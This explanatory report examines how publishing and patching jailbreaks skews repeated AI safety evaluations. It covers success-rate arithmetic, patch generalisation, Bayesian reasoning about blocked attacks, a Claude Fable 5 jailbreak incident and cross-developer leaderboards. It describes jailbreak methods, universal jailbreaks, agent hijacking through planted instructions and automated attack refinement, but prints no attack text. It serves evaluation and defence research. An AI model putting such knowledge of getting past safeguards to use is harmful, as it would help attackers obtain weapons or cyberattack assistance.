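# Effects of Publishing Jailbreaks on Repeated AI Safety Evaluations

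## What does a test with a jailbreak measure?

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets an AI model to produce something its safeguards should prevent. For example, a chatbot will normally refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but it may answer if the request is suitably disguised. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers look for jailbreaks because trying to break the safeguards is the most direct way to find out how good they are. They call this work red-teaming, and they repeat it on each new model and often on the same model some months later. However, a developer that learns of a jailbreak can block it, so a second test with the same jailbreak may measure little more than the block.

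### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns from a large body of text, which contains a good deal of chemistry, microbiology and computer security. Further training turns it into an assistant, including refusal training, which teaches it to decline certain requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that trains its assistant to follow a written constitution, which prohibits help with large-scale harm. Refusal training changes how the model responds to a request but does not reliably remove the knowledge behind the answer, so a jailbreak can still draw that knowledge out.

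Refusal training is the innermost of the hypothetical developer's defenses. The developer also runs a classifier (a separate AI system that sorts text into harmful and harmless) on every request, and a second one on the request and response together. Either can block the exchange. The developer suspends and then bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to come back. The developer also pays outsiders for jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has learned about.

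*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sorts such measures into three kinds. System safeguards stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep dangerous users away from it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Bounties and daily retraining are maintenance safeguards, and through them developers use the jailbreaks that have been found to improve the defences against those same jailbreaks.

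Commercial systems have much the same structure. Anthropic surrounds its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that deliberately flag some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. The margin complicates the counting of jailbreaks, since a tester can get past a classifier and still obtain nothing dangerous. Anthropic therefore distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the margin or into ambiguous territory, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class. The distinction can lead to public disagreement. In June 2026 a well-known hacker claimed on social media to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not show a jailbreak, because a true one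 would have to bypass the core safeguards. A claim of success means little unless the tester states which layer the attack passed and what the model produced.

Studies also define "universal" differently. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that converts any question into an input that draws the same response as unrestricted access would. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of several developers' models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as biology or cyberattack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) describes a recipe that works consistently enough to carry someone through a harmful process of many steps.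 A jailbreak that works on 80% of the requests in one domain passes the FAR.AI threshold but fails a strict reading of Clymer and colleagues' definition, so counts of universal jailbreaks from two studies can't be compared without checking the threshold each one used.

### Three quantities behind one result

Readers can interpret a single test result as a measure of any of three things. The first is whether the safeguards block this particular attack. The second is robustness, or how well the safeguards block attacks in general, including attacks the developer has never seen. The third is capability, or what the model can do for a user once the safeguards are bypassed.

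In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests a system in March with 100 harmful chemistry requests, using one jailbreak on all of them, and gets usable answers to 80. She reports the jailbreak to the developer. In June she tries the same requests and jailbreak on the updated system and gets usable answers to 2. She now knows that the system blocks this attack, so anyone who picked up the March jailbreak would mostly fail with it.

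The evaluator has learned almost nothing about robustness from the fall in the score from 80 to 2. The developer may have found and fixed the underlying weakness, in which case the next jailbreak would take her weeks. Or the developer may have trained a classifier to recognise one style of wording, in which case she could bring the score back to 80 with an afternoon of rephrasing. Either change would produce a score of 2. The fall also doesn't mean that the model has forgotten any chemistry. If the June system contains a newer model, it may well know more.

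Evaluators who want to measure a model's capability usually try to remove the effect of its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues refer to a "pre-mitigation" assistant, a version of the model that its developer has trained to answer every request. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the large developers, explains in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that those developers assess capability to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. A low score caused by refusals would make a dangerous model seem not to need them. Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, so that a low score reflects inability, and a jailbreak is one tool for it.

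The confusion also runs the other way, and inability can look like robustness. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 harmful prompts to eight models whose weights anyone can download, first as plain requests and then in versions disguised by known jailbreak techniques. Their main measure, the resilience gap, is the difference between the two conditions:

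$$RG = NVR_{baseline} - NVR_{attack},$$

where $NVR$ is the share of responses that do not violate the benchmark's safety standard. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Three of the larger models, however, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues leave open whether those models are robust, failed to make sense of the disguised prompts, or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. Errors in the scoring are a further candidate. A model too weak to decode a disguised request will score well, and so will one that rejects anything in a disguise, harmless requests included.

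Anthropic distinguished the quantities fairly well in its account of a bypass that Amazon researchers found in Fable 5 in June 2026. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure applies only to that technique, and Anthropic still expected people to find other jailbreaks. To check what the bypass had provided, the company gave the same tasks to weaker models, which could also do them.

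### Rates, attack sets and patches

Researchers usually report the results of such tests as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output, for a stated judge and number of tries. The judge is the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success. Researchers disagree about how well the common automated judges do this.

The number of tries sounds like a detail, but it can swamp everything else. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that most published rates are really the share of harmful *requests* on which the attacker eventually succeeded, and that studies differ in how many tries each request gets. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, then at least one of $K$ tries succeeds with probability

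$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

One published method sampled 392 responses per request. At that number, a request that gets through one time in a hundred counts as a success about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave 160 supposedly harmful prompts to an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, without a jailbreak. An earlier study had reported a 31% success rate on these prompts from one response each. With fifty responses each, at a setting that makes the model's output more random, the rate was 83%. The increase did not come from a new attack, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges.

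Evaluators use either a fixed attack set or adaptive testing. A fixed attack set is a list of attacks written in advance and run unchanged on every model. The MLCommons benchmark uses one, and its makers keep the list secret. In adaptive testing, the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Timm and colleagues call the two kinds static and dynamic, and they classify an attack as dynamic if it searches against the live target. A program that rewrites an attack once without seeing any reply is therefore static, while one that repeatedly queries the model and adjusts to its replies is dynamic. Their own comparison covers only static attacks because dynamic search takes far more resources. They acknowledge that static attacks tend to fail against the best-defended models, so withstanding them establishes only a minimal level of resilience.

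A patch is a change that a developer makes to the safeguards in response to a particular jailbreak. Patches vary in breadth, and an outsider usually cannot tell how broad a patch is from seeing an attack blocked. A patch can also change the system's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the reported jailbreak. For example, Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flagged more innocent requests during routine coding.

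### Why evaluators test again, and what has to stay the same

Safeguards that were good enough at launch may not remain so. Clymer and colleagues note that after a release, a much larger pool of people can look for holes and share what they find, so their hypothetical developer tests before deployment and then continuously for as long as the model is in use. New model versions need their own tests. The AI Security Institute, a government body, calls repeat evaluations "essential for tracking capabilities and safeguards over time". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, based its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its measures include independent external assessments of models, and a review of the framework itself at least once a year or after any material change.

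Buyers and regulators also want to compare developers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) criticizes developers for usually comparing each model with its own predecessor, which shows whether the model has improved but not how it compares with a rival.

Two results are comparable only if they use the same harmful requests, number of tries, model settings and judge. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a mismatch to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. A larger sample does not correct this kind of error. The subject of the requests matters as much as their number. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful content.

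The tester also has to know which safeguards the system has at the time of the test, and the model's name is not enough to identify them. Anthropic replaced a cybersecurity classifier on Fable 5 within weeks of launch and later adjusted the biology classifier to flag far fewer harmless requests. Testing a frozen system, in which the developer keeps both the model and its safeguards unchanged, would remove this uncertainty, but the frozen system would no longer be the one people use.

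Suppose an evaluator runs the same attacks twice, six months apart, with the same settings and the same judge. The developer's knowledge may still have changed between the two rounds. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity that depends on the requests and on the conditions of the attack, including who has what information. If the developer had never seen the attacks in the first round but has trained on them by the second, the two rates estimate different quantities, even though the test is the same. Clymer and colleagues guard against a version of this problem by letting their hypothetical developer use the red team's attacks for ordinary patching but not for any other training, so that the safeguards are not fitted to the habits of one group of testers.

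### Degrees of disclosure

Disclosure here means telling anyone outside the finder's team about a jailbreak. How much the developer knows depends on whom the finder told and what the finder told them. Each degree of disclosure disturbs later tests differently.

The most limited form of disclosure is a private report to one developer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe this process at OpenAI and Anthropic for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researcher must be admitted to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in Anthropic's case covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Only the developer that received the report can patch the jailbreak. If an evaluator then runs the same attack on several developers' models, that developer may score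 better only because it received the report.

Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can also share this kind of information with each other under an agreement the Forum brokered. The head start then extends to all member firms, but not to other developers.

Publication, or disclosure to everyone, can also be partial. A researcher can publish the general mechanism, meaning the kind of trick and why it works, and withhold the wording. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be free to do this once a fix is in place or a set period has passed, though people disagree about how much anyone should publish. For benchmarks, Maple and colleagues similarly propose telling developers about the general failure but showing the actual prompts only to authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

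The furthest degree of publication is posting the exact text, often on social media. Exact text is the easiest form for attackers to copy and for developers to block. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word public prompts to work poorly because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. They therefore took mechanisms from public sources and mostly wrote new attacks around them. Text on the open web can also end up in the training data of later models without anyone deciding to patch it. Maple and colleagues give this as one reason to keep benchmark prompts secret, since the more of them are public, the harder it is to establish that a model has not trained on them.

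## What happens to a jailbreak after it is disclosed?

When someone reports a jailbreak to a developer, the developer usually reproduces it and changes the safeguards to block it. Other developers may check whether their own models have the same weakness. If the jailbreak's text becomes public, researchers copy it into datasets, which companies can use to train new models and classifiers. Someone who reruns the jailbreak a year later may be testing a system whose developer has taken all of these steps or none of them, which heavily affects the result.

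### From the report to the training data

Anthropic takes reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive findings from outside researchers. It also receives reports from government testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked successive versions of the company's classifiers before and after release. These testers could see the classifiers' scores and use versions of the model without safeguards, so they could find weaknesses that an ordinary user would struggle to find.

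The developer then has to reproduce the jailbreak, since a single harmful answer may have been a chance result, and work out what an attacker would gain from it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process for this. The two agencies would reproduce each newly reported attack and its variants, and try the attack on models from across the industry. The variants matter because a developer that reproduces only the reported text doesn't learn what else the same weakness allows.

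Public jailbreaks can spread through websites where users share them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes one such site, JailbreakChat, which collected universal jailbreaks from early 2023 until 2024. Users uploaded jailbreaks, and after a brief vetting, other users voted on whether they worked. The most popular ones appeared at the top of the page, where both would-be attackers and developers could read them.

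Piet and colleagues later recovered archived copies of the site and combined them with a second collection of public jailbreaks and a large set of ordinary chatbot conversations. They released the resulting dataset, which contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. Any company can use a dataset like this to train a classifier on thousands of published jailbreaks, even if nobody there ever received a report or decided to make a patch. An evaluator who draws attacks from the same public collections may then be testing the classifier on its own training examples.

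### Kinds of patch

The narrowest patch blocks the exact text of the reported jailbreak. It is quick to make and rarely affects other users, but an attacker can get around it by changing a few words. A slightly broader filter matches character patterns typical of the jailbreak, so it also catches copies with small edits.

A developer can instead retrain a classifier on many variants of the reported jailbreak, written by a language model, along with ordinary requests so that the classifier learns the difference. The classifier should then recognise the same trick when it is reworded or used for a different harmful request, as long as the new version resembles the generated ones. Anthropic followed a related procedure when it loosened Fable 5's biology classifier. It rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, developed new training data from them, retrained the classifier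 and checked that it still generally caught harmful material.

Retraining the model itself takes longer and costs more. Piet and colleagues note that the refusal training of deployed models is often months behind the newest jailbreaks, while a developer can update a separate classifier much more often. Retraining could in principle generalise furthest, because the model might learn to recognise a harmful purpose under any disguise, but it might instead learn to distrust only one disguise.

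Developers sometimes redesign the safeguards instead of adding to them. The government testers built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in a form Anthropic's classifiers did not detect. Anthropic reports that it patched some of the other vulnerabilities the testers found, but restructured its safeguards to address this whole class of weakness. A redesign should generalise better than a patch fitted to examples, though Anthropic gives no figures for the improvement.

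In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well several quick patches generalise. They tested six published attack strategies on three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones, with a classifier in front of each model to screen requests. For each strategy, they gave the defence one successful example and had a language model write 1,000 imitations of it. They then separately tested the defence against fresh attacks in the same style, aimed at different harmful requests, and against new variants of the strategy, such as the same kind of disguise with a different encoding.

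The best patch was a classifier retrained on the imitations. On average it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the familiar style and by 93.6% for the unseen variants. The two figures look similar, but the share of successful attacks that survives the patch is very different:

$$\frac{1-0.936}{1-0.996}=\frac{0.064}{0.004}=16.$$

Suppose both kinds of attack had succeeded 50% of the time before the patch. Familiar attacks would now succeed about 0.2% of the time and the variants about 3.2%. An evaluator who retested only the disclosed style would report that the success rate had fallen by a factor of more than 240, although for the variants it fell by a factor of just over 15. The familiar attacks in this experiment were still new texts with new requests, so rerunning the exact text the developer received would probably overstate the gain even more.

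Retesting is also a poor way to tell a shallow patch from a deeper one. After one example per strategy, a pattern filter and the retrained classifier each cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but the filter lost much more of its effect on unseen variants than the classifier did. The depth of a patch depends on effort that outsiders don't see. Peng and colleagues found that generating more imitations per example greatly improved the retrained classifier, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

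I would expect real attackers to do better than the 93.6% suggests.

Peng and colleagues fixed their variants in advance, so nobody adjusted the attacks to the patched system, and they assumed that the developer would notice successful jailbreaks. Later work has also made jailbreaks easier to vary. By September 2025, the government testers had automated systems that refined attacks step by step, and they used one to turn a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards into an effective universal one. In February 2026, according to CNAS, the AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated method that needs only a closed system's responses.

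### The Claude Fable 5 case

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Both share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

Anthropic, government bodies and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. SC Media reports that the AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single questions about vulnerabilities within a few hours and extended it to multi-step tasks after about two days. However, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

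Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. This was separate from the hacker's claim that SecurityWeek covered. US officials learned of the finding within days. Accounts differ on how much chance Anthropic had to patch the jailbreak before the government acted. CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had to infer which report had prompted the order.

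The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government had never used export controls in this way. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the order to powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had previously advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether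 Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. In July, Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, S&P Global (2026) reports.

The severity of the jailbreak was disputed throughout. According to CNAS, the administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, and a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the findings told Fortune journalist Ma (2026) that the research was not geared toward offensive purposes. Anthropic's best evidence was its comparison with weaker models, in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

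This is good evidence that an attacker would have gained little from the jailbreak, but weaker evidence that the safeguards worked as intended. Anthropic says the classifiers should allow the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, but should block the automatic generation of exploits. Amazon's researchers obtained one exploit demonstration, so the safeguards let through a kind of output they were supposed to block, even if this one was harmless.

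On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing his department's evaluation of the risks the models "now" presented. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, saw a letter in which Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

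Between the order and the redeployment, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The block rate of over 99% comes from one sentence in Anthropic's redeployment announcement and covers only the reported technique. Anthropic does not say how many attempts there were, how much their wording varied, or whether anyone changed the technique to get around the new classifier. The figure is therefore closest to Peng and colleagues' result for familiar attacks, and Anthropic published no figure for unseen variants. It also gave no block rate for the old classifier on the same attempts, so readers can't calculate how much more the new one blocks.

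Repeated tries would also raise an attacker's chances. At a 1% success rate per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Anthropic adds that in the rare cases where the model does respond, the information may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and that its monitoring might catch anyone who tried so often. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgement covers more than the single technique, but Anthropic, whose product CAISI was testing, reports it without numbers.

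### How attacks and detectors age

Even a good patch is based on the jailbreaks the developer knew about when making it. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. An evaluator who kept testing it on the first month's jailbreaks would have seen a constant score while its performance on newer ones declined.

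Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector each week on the latest prompts, which it labelled as harmful or harmless itself, without new labels from people. This reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms held to 0.1% of harmless prompts. It worked because the jailbreaks people shared in 2023 changed gradually, so a detector trained on one version could usually recognise the next.

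Self-training fails when an attack is completely new, so the team built a second method for such cases. It combines a suspected jailbreak with other requests known to be harmful and checks whether a model answers them. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the self-trained detector missed overall, but it caught some machine-generated attacks that the self-trained detector had missed.

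These results probably overstate how well the defense works. The dataset contains only single-message jailbreaks written by people, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector. For many of the jailbreaks, they also had to estimate how often people used them from votes on the website. Still, self-training complicates repeated evaluations, because a developer that retrains its detector on its own traffic could train on an evaluator's attacks during the first round of testing, even if no one reports them.

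Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *JailMeter* that published attacks lose their effect. They applied 11 published jailbreak methods to 60 harmful requests and ran the resulting 660 attacks on four Llama models and eight GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training has improved.

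It may have, but patching would produce the same pattern, since the methods were already public and the developers of the later models could have trained on them. To save money and treat the methods equally, the team used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini wherever a method needed a model to write or refine its attacks, then reused those attacks on all 12 targets, so some attacks may have failed on newer models because they fitted an older one. Some of the smaller models also resisted complicated attacks only because they could not follow the instructions.

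To distinguish patching from general robustness, the team would have needed a second group of attacks, comparable in strength to the first but unknown to every developer. General robustness would be the more likely explanation if newer models resisted both groups equally well, and patching would be more likely if they resisted only the published attacks.

A jailbreak's success rate can also appear to fall because a later study judges responses differently. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the response completely answers the original harmful request. The automated judge they used for the 12 models matched human labels on about 95% of 330 difficult responses, while eight judges from earlier work matched them on between 29% and 81%. Under the stricter standard, some methods had much lower success rates than their inventors had reported. Huang and colleagues explain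 that these methods often reword a request so much that it no longer asks for the same information, so the model answers but gives the attacker nothing useful. Anyone comparing an old published rate with a new one may therefore mistake the effect of more accurate scoring for an improvement in safeguards.

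## Is a patched jailbreak still useful as a test?

Rerunning a patched jailbreak is still useful to an evaluator, but mainly in the rare cases when it works. Almost any developer can block an attack it already knows about, so a block does little to distinguish a well-defended model from a badly defended one.

### The arithmetic of blocks and failures

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It combines the prior, which is the estimate before the evidence arrives, with the probability of seeing that evidence under each explanation. Here the explanations are that the model is robust and that it is weak. All the numbers in this example are invented.

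Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is robust. She tries a jailbreak that nobody outside her team knows. A robust model would block it 95% of the time, and a weak one 30% of the time. Now imagine 10,000 models like this, 3,000 of them robust and 7,000 weak. The jailbreak fails against 2,850 of the robust models and 2,100 of the weak ones. Of the 4,950 models that block it, 2,850 are robust, which is 58%. Writing $R$ for robust, $W$ for weak and $B$ for a block, the same calculation is

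$$P(R\mid B)=\frac{P(B\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(B\mid R)\,P(R)+P(B\mid W)\,P(W)}=\frac{0.95\times 0.30}{0.95\times 0.30+0.30\times 0.70}\approx 0.58.$$

If the jailbreak works, the model is one of the remaining 150 robust models or one of the 4,900 weak ones, so the chance that it is robust drops to 3%. Either result moves the evaluator's estimate far from the initial 30%.

She then reports the jailbreak, and the developer patches it. A robust model now blocks it 99.8% of the time and a weak one 95%. Rates like these could arise because the attack has to get past both the general safeguards and the patch. On the robust model, the general safeguards let 5% of attempts through and the patch misses 4% of those, so 0.2% succeed. On the weak model, the general safeguards let 70% through and the patch misses about 7% of those, so roughly 5% succeed.

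Of the 10,000 models, 9,644 now block the jailbreak, and 2,994 of these are robust, so a block raises the evaluator's estimate of the probability that a model is robust only from 30% to 31%. The jailbreak works on the other 356 models, of which 6 are robust, so a success lowers the estimate to 1.7%.

| Invented case | Robust models that block | Weak models that block | Chance of robustness after a block | Chance of robustness after a success |
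|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | 95% | 30% | 58% | 3% |
| After a patch | 99.8% | 95% | 31% | 1.7% |
| After a less certain patch | 99% | 95% | 31% | 8% |

In the last row, robust models block the jailbreak 99% of the time instead of 99.8%. This small difference means the jailbreak works on 30 of the robust models instead of 6, which raises the estimate after a successful jailbreak from 1.7% to 8%. A model's failure against a patched jailbreak can therefore be weaker evidence than a failure against a new one, which left the estimate at 3%. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a careful developer is to have patched the jailbreak.

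Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn about a jailbreak. This supports a figure near the top of the range for a developer that has received a report and had time to act on it. The figure could be much lower for a developer that nobody told. The evaluator needs to find out which case applies before drawing conclusions from a failure.

The jailbreak also works less often after disclosure, on fewer than 4% of the imaginary models compared with about half before. Averaged over both outcomes, the new jailbreak moves the evaluator's estimate by 27 percentage points and the patched one by 2. She would need to see about two dozen patched jailbreaks blocked in a row to raise her estimate as much as one blocked new jailbreak does. That number assumes the results are independent, but the same team probably patched all of them in the same way, so the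 twentieth block adds less than the first.

Davies reported in December 2025 that every frontier model was still vulnerable to jailbreaking, so real models don't fall neatly into two groups, and "robust" can only mean better defended than most.

### Checking that a fix survives the next version

Software engineers run regression tests after every change to check that faults they have already fixed have not come back. Patched jailbreaks work well as regression tests because the only aim is to check whether the old protection is still there.

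A patched jailbreak can start working again for several reasons. A new model has gone through different refusal training, and it may phrase harmful answers in ways an older classifier does not recognise. A developer may also loosen a classifier so that it blocks fewer innocent users, as Anthropic did with the biology classifier on Fable 5, and this can reopen a gap the developer had closed months earlier.

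According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra included regression tests to make sure that all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods "remain covered", along with a new wave of attacks by its latest internal attackers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the new attacks served to validate the improvements. It was sensible to use both. If an old jailbreak had worked, OpenAI would have known that it had lost a protection, and it could hardly have claimed to be unaware of the jailbreak. But only the new attacks could give much evidence about attacks that OpenAI had not yet seen.

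Another of OpenAI's figures is harder to interpret. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell nearly fivefold. OpenAI credits new training techniques, but it does not say how many of the jailbreaks it already knew about when it trained Astra, or whether it trained on them. If it did train on them, part of the gain comes from patching. The figure also seems to cover only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI's classifiers would have caught some of the requests that the model let through.

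Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, proposes that companies publish attack success rates for each family of attack whenever they release a model, and deploy the model only if the results have not worsened for the top three attack procedures. The breakdown matters because an average can hide a patched jailbreak that works again. If a developer tests 50 jailbreaks and one goes from never working to always working, the overall success rate rises by just two percentage points, even though an attacker needs only one that works.

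### Checking whether other developers have fixed it

A jailbreak that one developer has patched may still work on another developer's models, or on the same developer's next one. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request when they asked directly. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had made for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked on 100% of the requests without any changes.

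Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates DeepSeek made to the safeguards had failed to address a publicly known weakness. They also tried two other attacks, each of which succeeded 99.6% of the time. Those results alone would have shown that the safeguards were weak, but the old jailbreak also showed that publication had not led to an effective fix. How badly this reflects on DeepSeek depends partly on whether anyone there had seen the post, which the test could not establish.

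DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run a copy. The company cannot patch copies that other people already have. This helps repeated evaluation, because an evaluator who reruns a jailbreak on the same downloaded copy should get about the same result every time, however famous the jailbreak has become. The developer's knowledge of the jailbreak affects the comparison only when the evaluator tests a new version or uses a service to which the developer can add filters. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official service, so the company had an opportunity to block the jailbreak there too.

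The US government has used a well-known jailbreak technique to compare different companies' models. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, evaluated three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's announcement of the results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (30 September 2025), reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under what the announcement calls a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

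The 94% success rate is strong evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, because any careful developer would have had a good chance to block a common technique by September 2025. The 8% success rate against the American models is much weaker evidence that their safeguards were strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic may simply have trained against this technique. Two months later, Davies found that every frontier model was still vulnerable.

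CAISI's hijacking tests do suggest a broader weakness in DeepSeek's models. In hijacking, an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. NIST reports that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. A missing patch for one jailbreak would not explain this result, because hijacking is a different kind of attack.

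The way CAISI ran the models may also have affected the gap. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights instead of through the companies' services. This cannot be true of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so it presumably applies only to the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss. If so, some of the American models were protected by their developers' filters, while the DeepSeek models had only their refusal training. Attackers can also run DeepSeek's models without filters, so the comparison is a reasonable guide to what attackers could do, but a poorer guide to how well each company trained its models to refuse. Comparing DeepSeek's models with gpt-oss alone would be the fairest way to judge that training, but NIST's announcement gives a single figure for all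 the American models.

Ticong also gives different ranges, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models, perhaps because they cover different models or kinds of request. The announcement also had a political purpose. It responded to a White House plan that directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed that American AI "dominates". CAISI was more cautious. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, it called the results preliminary and said they were not an endorsement of any model. None of this could plausibly explain a gap of 86 percentage points, but it is a reason not to treat the 8% as proof that the American models are safe.

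### Setting a minimum bar

Known attacks can also define a level of protection that every model should reach. FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its leaderboard in July 2026. Under the standard, nobody should be able to use a known or easily found version of certain common jailbreaks to get reliable, practical help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that any frontier developer can meet this bar, because other developers already use the necessary defences in their products and have described them publicly.

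The team started with 67 jailbreak techniques. Most came from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and a few were its own. It randomly assembled 1,000 attacks from these, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team ran all 1,500 against each model. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in late June and early July, and the newer Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July. By then Fable 5 had the classifier Anthropic added after the Amazon report.

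The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the team first tried each attack on a small sample of requests and continued with only the promising attacks. The team then tested those that passed the early rounds on all 72 requests in a domain, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it reached the 75% threshold (54 of 72).

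| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
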